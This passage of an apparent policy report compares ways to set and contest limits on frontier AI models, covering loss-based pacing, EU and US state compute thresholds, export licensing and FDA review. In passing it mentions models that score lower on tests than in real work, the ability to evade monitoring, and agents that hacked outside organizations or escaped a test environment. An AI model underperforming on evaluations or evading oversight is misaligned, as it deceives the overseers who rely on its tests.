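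Testers can give a model similar problems in a test and in what appears to be ordinary scientific work, then compare the results. If the model does clearly better in the second setting, its test score is too low, and no guard band based on random error would be wide enough.

### Kaplan's essay on measuring capabilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on a set of test tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a large language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would control the pace of development, so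 they would also apply to models that no company has yet offered for release.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own curve, and described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

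This is the elicitation problem in another form. A measure can have little random error and still rank two models in the wrong order, and measuring it more precisely won't help. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI acknowledged using only a small amount of unseen text, so loss may not even be very precise here.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this concern. A company, they write, could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing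 safety argument.

Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

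The biggest obstacle to treating companies alike may be that loss depends on each company's training data and on how its models split text into pieces. Two companies' models could have the same loss and still be quite different, so a common limit would require scoring the same text in the same way. Mowshowitz thinks loss is most useful at first for tracking one company's models over time. Training compute, which some laws use as a trigger, is easier to compare across companies but is an even weaker indicator of what a model can do.

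Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but measuring them again requires tests with a limited number of tasks and a chosen level of effort. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

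None of Kaplan's measures would show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Pachocki had listed as one weakness of his own proposal that loss is far removed from evaluations people can act on. A company could stay within a shared limit on loss and still need a laboratory trial, a panel of experts and a rule for inconclusive results before it knew what safeguards its model required.

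## European and state law: published triggers and the right to contest them

The EU, California and New York each publish a training-compute threshold above which their strictest rules for AI models apply, so a developer can check the threshold before training begins. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers whose models cross the threshold have extra duties, but none of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

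### How the EU classifies a model

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. A company has to choose both figures before it starts, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, notes that training takes considerable planning and upfront allocation of computing resources.

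The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the EU market, must then notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider has two weeks from when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that notification can therefore be due before training is complete.

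The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including benchmark results and the number of users, but doesn't assign them weights. In Kaplow's terms, providers face something close to a rule above 10^25 FLOP and a standard below it.

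European law requires providers of models with systemic risk, including open models, to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The US framework reportedly exempts open models from review, so an American developer could release an open model without US testing and still have to meet all the European requirements.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

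A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. For example, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider may argue that the model can't match the most advanced ones. Like "state-of-the-art" in the US framework, that comparison shifts as rivals improve, so a model far behind the leaders would have a better case than an equally capable one released two years earlier.

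If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Submitting arguments therefore doesn't postpone the duties, and a cautious provider would comply while it waits for the Commission's answer, for which Article 52 sets no deadline.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each decision to keep the designation. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the last designation decision. Reassessment therefore suits a provider whose model has since been overtaken by rivals, but is little use to one that thinks the original decision was wrong. The Commission carries out the reassessment itself. To have another body review the decision, the provider would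 have to go to the EU's courts, which can annul Commission decisions.

Six months is also a long wait in this industry. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest model in June 2026, and by November the company had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

No provider is publicly known to have tried to rebut the presumption or requested a reassessment, and no designation has become public. This isn't very surprising, because the leading companies could hardly argue that their best models are unlike the most advanced ones. The scientific panel also first met only in the summer of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So nobody outside the Commission knows how strong an argument has to be to succeed. Other providers would learn a good deal from the first decision if the Commission published its reasons.

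### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, get access to a model for testing, and order a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases, according to the law firm WSGR, it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

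A European recall should be less surprising than the US order against Fable 5 was. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue normally comes before a binding order, and that the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Anthropic also gave the US government commitments, but only after losing access to its market.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it holds with providers individually. A provider that takes part can learn what the office thinks of its safeguards, but the dialogues may not help other companies much unless the office publishes its conclusions.

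The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

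By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. A company that knows exactly how much compute it used can therefore still be unsure what the law requires. No fine or recall had become public by early December.

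Release dates also affect how the Commission treats similar models. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Two equally capable models released a few weeks apart that summer could therefore have different obligations for up to two years.

The office also has to choose which providers to examine first. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI wanted them to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is probably the best use of a small staff, though a model just outside that group might get much less scrutiny than one just inside it.

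### One trigger, several sets of risk tiers

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be when it goes on sale. Most leading developers set that limit under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that they can follow to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Providers that don't sign must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

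The Code's safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory defines its own risk tiers and explains in its safety framework how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, or guard band, for errors such as weak elicitation, but the Code doesn't prescribe its width.

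Aster and Birch could therefore still disagree under European law. If both train models with 3 × 10^25 operations, both must notify the Commission, but Aster may set its highest acceptable tier at 50 hacking tasks and Birch at 80. Both companies have complied if the Commission considers both tiers justified.

Writing the Code this way made sense because the leading companies already had thresholds that measured different things. If Europe had set a single number for hacking capability in 2025, it would probably have been obsolete by the time Mythos Preview appeared.

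The Code also gives the Commission a way to narrow the gap. For each model, signatories send the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the model's risks and describes when that justification would no longer hold. One office can therefore compare Aster's reasoning with Birch's and ask Birch why 80 is safe. It can also look at its own test results. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The results could be directly comparable if the agency used the same tests for both.

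In February the office set up a group to make application of the Code coherent across its 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives providers a detailed checklist for the part of the Code on who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks its risks. Two companies could assign these roles in the same way and still disagree about whether a capability threshold should be set at 50 or 80 tasks.

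### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also leave these thresholds to developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies models that could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers therefore share a definition of the harm, but each decides what level of capability makes it too likely.

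As first passed by the legislature in 2025, New York's bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The standard was vague, but it would have applied to every covered company, and a court could have compared one company's conduct with another's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, though New York added an oversight office in its financial regulator.

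| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute trigger | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Company size | Any | Framework duty only above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Less compute but equal ability | Commission can designate the model | Not covered | Not covered |
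| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Requiring a company to obey its own framework does constrain it. If Birch has promised to restrict any model that solves 80 tasks, it can't quietly ignore a score of 82 because a rival has just launched something better. California's attorney general can seek a penalty, and Birch's customers know what to expect. But Birch may change its framework. If the change is material, Birch has 30 days under SB 53 to publish the new version with a justification, and the new threshold doesn't have to be as strict as the old one. Birch can therefore weaken its promise when it wants to, although doing so in public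 may be embarrassing.

A framework also has to be specific enough for others to tell when a company has violated it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as having High capability in hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Such disputes give companies a reason to write vaguely, since precise commitments are easier to enforce.

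The state laws would have changed little about the main decisions of 2026, because they hold each company to its own framework. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its published policies probably didn't require it to, and OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra after judging its safeguards sufficient for a Critical model. Both choices can comply with such laws, but they might have been harder to defend if the companies had swapped frameworks.

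### How well does compute work as a trigger?

Compute avoids most of the measurement problems that affect hacking and biology tests. Measuring it doesn't depend on luck or on how well the model is prompted, and a model can't deliberately lower the result. A regulator with access to a company's records can check it fairly easily, but outsiders have to estimate it. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

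More seriously, he also revealed that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models are not "frontier models" under California law, however good they are at hacking, and the law would not require a safety report before their release. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, and it would still be covered as a company if it had trained even one larger model. A rival that had reached the same ability without ever exceeding 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law.

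The European threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still catches those models. It should also keep catching models of similar ability for longer. Suppose that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 8 × 10^25 next year, which is below the American thresholds, but would take four years to fall to Europe's 10^25. By then, the European threshold would also catch many models far behind the leaders, and the Commission could expect more requests for exceptions.

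The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of Parliament, and it must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only legislators can adopt them. A flexible threshold is more likely to stay relevant, but a company planning a two-year project would prefer a fixed one.

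The effect of even a well-chosen compute threshold depends on which compute counts towards it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, using far less compute than it took to train the large one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission adds the large model's compute to the small model's total, so a company can't escape the rules just by selling the smaller copy.

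EU law is more lenient towards other companies that modify a model. They normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could use a small fraction of that amount to train an open model further on hacking tasks and make it considerably more dangerous. The Commission could still designate the modified model, but it would first have to find out that the model existed.

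## Export licensing: how case-by-case decisions are coordinated and appealed

Export licensing is a much older system of case-by-case decisions. The US Commerce Department rules on about 30,000 applications a year to export dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It shares the work with three other departments under written deadlines, and an exporter whose application is denied can appeal. In practice, decisions are slower and harder to predict than the written procedure suggests.

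### From application to decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell a precision laser to a research institute in India. It first finds the entry on Commerce's control list whose technical description fits the laser. That classification, together with the destination, buyer and intended use, determines whether the company needs a license. A company that is unsure can ask Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose rules in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* require it to answer within 14 days.

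If the laser needs a license, the company files an application that names the item, the buyer and the use. Within nine days, BIS must take a first step, such as approving the application, announcing plans to deny it, or referring it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite its legal basis. If a department misses the deadline, it counts as having no objection.

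If the departments disagree, the application goes up through a series of committees that President Clinton (1995) set up in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*. The order gives the government 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president, and the time limits for the separate steps add up to exactly 90 days.

| Step | Who acts | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
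| First processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant | 14 | 53 |
| Time to object | Any dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to object | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
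| Time to object | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The time limit for a decision pauses while the applicant answers questions and during certain checks on the buyer. The president has no deadline. The exporter may present information to the Operating Committee in person, but only departments can appeal a decision to a higher level.

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, said in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1 percent of applications reached the committee and 5 to 10 percent of its decisions went on to the next level. With 38,000 applications a year, that would mean some 380 disputes before the committee and 20 to 40 at the next level.

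Disputes often arose because earlier decisions on similar cases were inconsistent, so part of the committee's job was to resolve those inconsistencies. According to Kim, officials worked on the principle that a department unhappy with the result the regulations required should try to change the regulations rather than decide one case differently. The second committee also gave guidance for similar future applications. But a company learned only the decision on its own application, not the details behind it, so any consistency the committees achieved was of limited use to exporters trying to plan.

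### How long decisions take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, taking 38 days on average and approving 85 percent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 60 days for calendar 2024 and 62 days for 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. BIS considers the 2025 average expeditious because it is well under 90 days and a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work.

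Exporters describe much longer waits. The Washington think tank CSIS surveyed 31 companies, mostly large chip firms, in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. More than half said their reviews averaged over 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. The sample is small, and companies with complaints may have been more willing to respond.

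The two sets of figures could both be correct. The official average covers applications that BIS has processed, so a pending application doesn't count until BIS decides it. If officials settle 90 applications in 40 days each and hold 10 others all year, the year's average is still 40 days. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be waiting at the final stage for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) likewise cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

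This is possible because an application isn't approved by default when BIS doesn't respond, although the Defense Department's silence counts as no objection. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30 percent of companies thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

### What audits have found

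The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that BIS had an adequate process for approving applications for China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Auditors reviewed 76 of the 17,801 approvals and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If they chose the 76 at random, the true error rate could have been as high as 3.9 percent, or nearly 700 licenses.

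The audit also provides little evidence about consistency. Where the regulations leave room for judgment, one officer can approve a sale and another can refuse a nearly identical one without either breaking a rule. To find such pairs, an auditor would have to compare approvals with denials.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Export Controls* (2025) found that reviewers at other departments did not have easy access to all the information BIS had about a buyer. Some recommended denial just to start the dispute process and get the missing information. Two similar applications could therefore take different routes depending on which files their reviewers could see.

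While searching old cases for precedents, Defense officials also happened to find seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing this for five of them and said the removed conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. That may be true, but a past license is of little use to reviewers as a precedent if the version on file differs from the one the committee approved.

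The largest inconsistency in the official figures is between two administrations. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. According to the bureau's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for sales to companies on the list, most of them for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new licenses for such sales.

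The report's charge that the earlier officials were "rubber-stamping" seems unfair. In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided on nearly $560 billion of applications involving listed Chinese companies and approved $222 billion, about 40 percent (BIS, 2024). Some of the later drop may be because companies no longer bothered to apply. Still, an exporter selling the same part to the same Chinese customer would probably have had a fair chance of approval in 2021 and almost none in 2025.

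### What exporters can predict

The control list is the most predictable part of the system. Its entries give technical limits, such as a laser's power or a chip's speed, so an exporter can often classify its own product with a data sheet. Otherwise, it can request a ruling from BIS, which processed 3,700 of these requests in 2023. An exporter can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how the regulations apply to its plans, and BIS must respond within 30 days.

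A classification shows whether a sale needs a license but not whether the exporter will get one. For many combinations of item and destination, the regulations also state a policy for reviewing applications. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. Like the burdens of proof for inconclusive biology tests, these presumptions set a default outcome. "Case-by-case review" has no default, so it is the hardest policy for exporters to plan around.

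Before BIS denies a license, it must send the exporter a notice that gives the legal basis for the denial, the specific considerations behind it as far as national security allows, any changes that would make officials reconsider, and the name of someone to call. The exporter then has 20 days to respond. Anthropic says it got nothing like this before it had to withdraw Fable 5.

### Letters to one company: Nvidia's H20

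All this helps much less when Commerce uses an "is informed" letter, the private notice it later used against Anthropic, to require a license for something the control list does not cover. Such a letter can be a sensible stopgap. In August 2022, Commerce sent one to Nvidia about its A100 and H100 chips, and six weeks later it published a rule that covered every company's chips above certain limits.

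Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to stay under the export limits that Commerce updated in October 2023. One limit was a total processing performance of 2,400, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H20 scored 2,368. On April 9, 2025, the government still told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20 in how fast they exchange data with their memory (memory bandwidth) or with other chips (interconnect bandwidth).

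Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July, officials assured the company that it would get licenses. In August, BIS began to grant them, and President Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. An exporter reading the regulations in March could not have predicted the license requirement, the approvals that in practice reversed it, or the government's share of the revenue.

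Commerce had a fair reason to re-examine the H20, which its maker had designed to score 1.3 percent below the limit. The processing score also did not account for memory speed, which matters a great deal for running AI models, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. But these are reasons to publish a limit on memory bandwidth. AMD learned separately that its MI308 chip also needed a license, so the two rivals got similar treatment, but any other company designing a chip for China had no public rule to consult. The bureau's annual report presents the H20 restriction as an expansion of export controls, yet its list of regulatory changes from January 20 to September 30, 2025 includes no rule imposing it.

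### The January 2026 chip rule

Until January 2026, Commerce reviewed applications to sell stronger chips to China under a presumption of denial. A rule it published that month allowed case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20.

The rule also requires an exporter to show, among other things, that American customers can get enough of the chip, that its sales to China will stay below half of its US sales of the same product, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. A company can check most of these conditions in advance, and they are the same for Nvidia and AMD, so the rule is much more predictable than the H20 letter. However, a company that meets every condition still gets only a review, not guaranteed approval.

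The two decisions are hard to reconcile as judgments about danger, because officials required a license for the H20 in April 2025 and then, nine months later, dropped the presumption against licensing a far stronger chip. The administration had changed its policy on selling chips to China, as governments may, but the hardware was about as dangerous as before.

### Appeals and the courts

Part 756 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, *Appeals and Judicial Review*, gives an exporter 45 days to appeal a denial. The under secretary who heads the bureau decides the appeal or delegates it to another bureau official. The exporter can request an informal hearing, but the under secretary may refuse. The decision is final and must be issued in writing, with reasons, "within a reasonable time". The denial stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it.

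This appeal is rather weak because the reviewer runs the agency that made the decision. It could correct a licensing officer's mistake but is unlikely to overturn a policy set by senior officials. Exporters can't use it to challenge a regulation or a refusal to remove a company from the Entity List. Part 756 doesn't exclude company-specific letters, so a company that receives one can probably appeal. To do so, Anthropic would have had to ask Under Secretary Kessler to overrule his boss, Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

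Courts have less power to review export licensing decisions than the decisions of most agencies. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly all export licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The main exceptions concern penalties. The export law of 1979 also had such an exemption, and the National Academies noted in a 1991 study that it was the only major export control statute with one.

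A company can still argue in court that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers. It would have a hard time challenging a decision only on the grounds that Commerce treated a rival differently, even though ordinary administrative law considers such differences a classic sign of an arbitrary decision. If the decision relied on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge but not to the company.

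Judges are poorly placed to assess what a foreign army could do with a laser, which is a reason to keep them out of export licensing. But in other fields they routinely decide whether officials treated two nearly identical applications differently.

### Supercomputers: a limit that moved 27-fold in six years

Commerce had to revise its published thresholds as computers got faster, long before AI models forced it to do the same. In October 1995, the Clinton administration set the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia at 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), with a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. The civilian limit rose to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 by January 2002, doubling about every 16 months on average.

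Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export threshold. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer so powerful that the government treated it as a weapon. Congress had made the problem worse in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 to these countries. It also required the president to wait 180 days after announcing an increase in that figure before the increase took effect. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

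The formula for measuring computing power also became outdated. It suited single machines better than clusters of many linked processors, so Commerce replaced it in 2006. Exporters could calculate whether a computer exceeded the limit under either formula, whereas developers can't do the same for a model when the hacking benchmark is classified. But equally powerful computers could fall on different sides of the limit depending on the year of sale.

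That kind of inconsistency was deliberate and made sense. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had argued that a useful limit must be above the performance of computers that are too common to control and below what the most worrying military applications need. Once computers that are too common to control can run those applications, no useful limit remains. The same reasoning could justify the "state-of-the-art" test in the US framework for AI models.

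### Encryption and the Bernstein case

Encryption limits were even simpler to apply, because every company knew the length of its keys. In the early 1990s, software companies could easily get permission to export mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one.

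The limit was predictable but increasingly pointless. In January 1997, graduate student Ian Goldberg broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. By then, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Meanwhile, foreign companies were free to sell stronger products. In January 2000, Commerce allowed exports of most retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

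A lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had added to the pressure. In 1992 the State Department told him that Snuffle, an encryption program he wanted to publish, counted as a munition and needed a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech, and a federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority held that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over scientific expression. It also objected that the 90-day limit didn't bind the president and that applicants couldn't get meaningful review in court.

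These same weaknesses make licensing hard to predict. But the ruling never became a precedent, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final answer. How far the ruling's reasoning would protect an AI model is still disputed, which matters for any proposal to license models.

### How EU countries share their refusals

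In the European Union, each member state issues its own export licenses under a common dual-use regulation. An exporter refused a license in one country might apply through a subsidiary in another, and a refusal might only shift the sale to a company in a neighboring country. The regulation includes a safeguard against this that is rare among separate decision-makers.

A national authority that refuses a license must notify the other member states and the Commission. Before a member state grants a license, it must check whether another has refused an "essentially identical transaction", meaning one for items with practically the same technical characteristics and the same end user or recipient. If so, it must first consult the country that refused, which normally has ten working days to answer. The consulting country may still approve the sale, but must explain its decision to the others.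 Countries must review their refusals within three years, so that an old refusal doesn't block a customer indefinitely.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records 487 refusals in 2024, about one for every 38 individual licenses. The consultation duty therefore arises in relatively few cases and adds little work. The Commission also runs a secure electronic system through which national authorities exchange licensing information.

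EU member states can add items to their own national control lists, and the Commission publishes a compilation of these lists. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), another member state can then require a license for a listed item without adding the item to its own list.

The refusal notices encourage caution, because only a refusal triggers a consultation. A country that wants to refuse a sale doesn't have to consult one that approved the same sale last month. The definition of the same sale is also narrow, and doesn't cover the same machine for a different factory. Exporters don't see the shared records, so the notices improve consistency more than predictability.

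### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The government's choice of trusted partners for unreleased AI models closely resembles export licensing. In both, officials decide whether a named organization may have a named product, partly on secret information about that organization. Deadlines, denial notices that give reasons, and a process for escalating disagreements between departments would all fit this work without major changes. A version of the European consultation rule would also fit. If officials had refused a security firm early access to one developer's model, they would have to look up that refusal before approving the same firm for a rival's comparable model.

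Unlike a licensed export, a general release has no named buyer. An export denial usually loses a company one sale, while a refusal to release a model keeps it off the whole market, so a weak appeals process does more harm. A list of approved buyers also does little to prevent misuse by people who already live in the United States, whom export controls mostly don't cover.

Technical limits transfer poorly to AI models because a model's hacking score depends on the testers' methods, whereas a chip's processing score or an encryption key's length is the same whoever measures it. A government could copy the control list's format for AI models, but each entry would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

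The small number of model releases is another obstacle. With 30,000 export license applications a year, an auditor can look for pairs of similar cases, and officials can learn from precedents. Only a few leading AI models come out each year, and each differs from the last. The comparison with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had to rely on two cases, and even a perfectly kept record would add only a few more each year.

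Officials can't recall a chip once it has left the country, so they have to be fairly sure before they approve its export. The developer of a hosted AI model, however, can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model after release, which is a reason to approve such models faster and with conditions. Open models are more like exported chips, because developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

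## Drug approval: how much decisions vary under one legal standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides case by case, but it applies one published standard to every new drug and releases its reviewers' reports after an approval. Researchers have used those reports to measure how much its decisions vary. Much of the variation they found has a medical explanation, but in borderline cases the outcome has sometimes depended on which officials reviewed the application.

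### What the law asks for

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The current definition, quoted in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), requires this evidence to come from adequate and well-controlled investigations. Qualified experts must be able to conclude from it "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect its label claims.

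A well-controlled trial separates the drug's effect from the placebo effect, biased observation and the natural course of the disease. Usually the researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and neither patients nor doctors know who got which. The company also names a primary endpoint in advance, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, such as survival or the number of heart attacks.

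For decades the FDA generally expected two such trials. Since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as earlier trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The FDA must still find that the benefits outweigh the risks, so side effects acceptable in a cancer drug could lead it to reject a hay fever pill.

In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, because nobody knows exactly what experts could responsibly conclude until the results are in. But the FDA has added more specific criteria. Its regulations list the features of a well-controlled trial, and its guidance for many diseases describes the endpoints the agency will accept.

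### Finding out early

Companies can learn what the FDA thinks before its final decision. The agency wants them to discuss early in development how they plan to prove effectiveness, and no later than a meeting held before the large final trials. A company can also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which reviewers examine the design of a planned trial. If they agree in writing, the FDA can't abandon the agreement after the trial begins unless the company consents or a substantial scientific issue comes up. A company can therefore know a good deal about what would count as proof of effectiveness before it knows whether its drug works.

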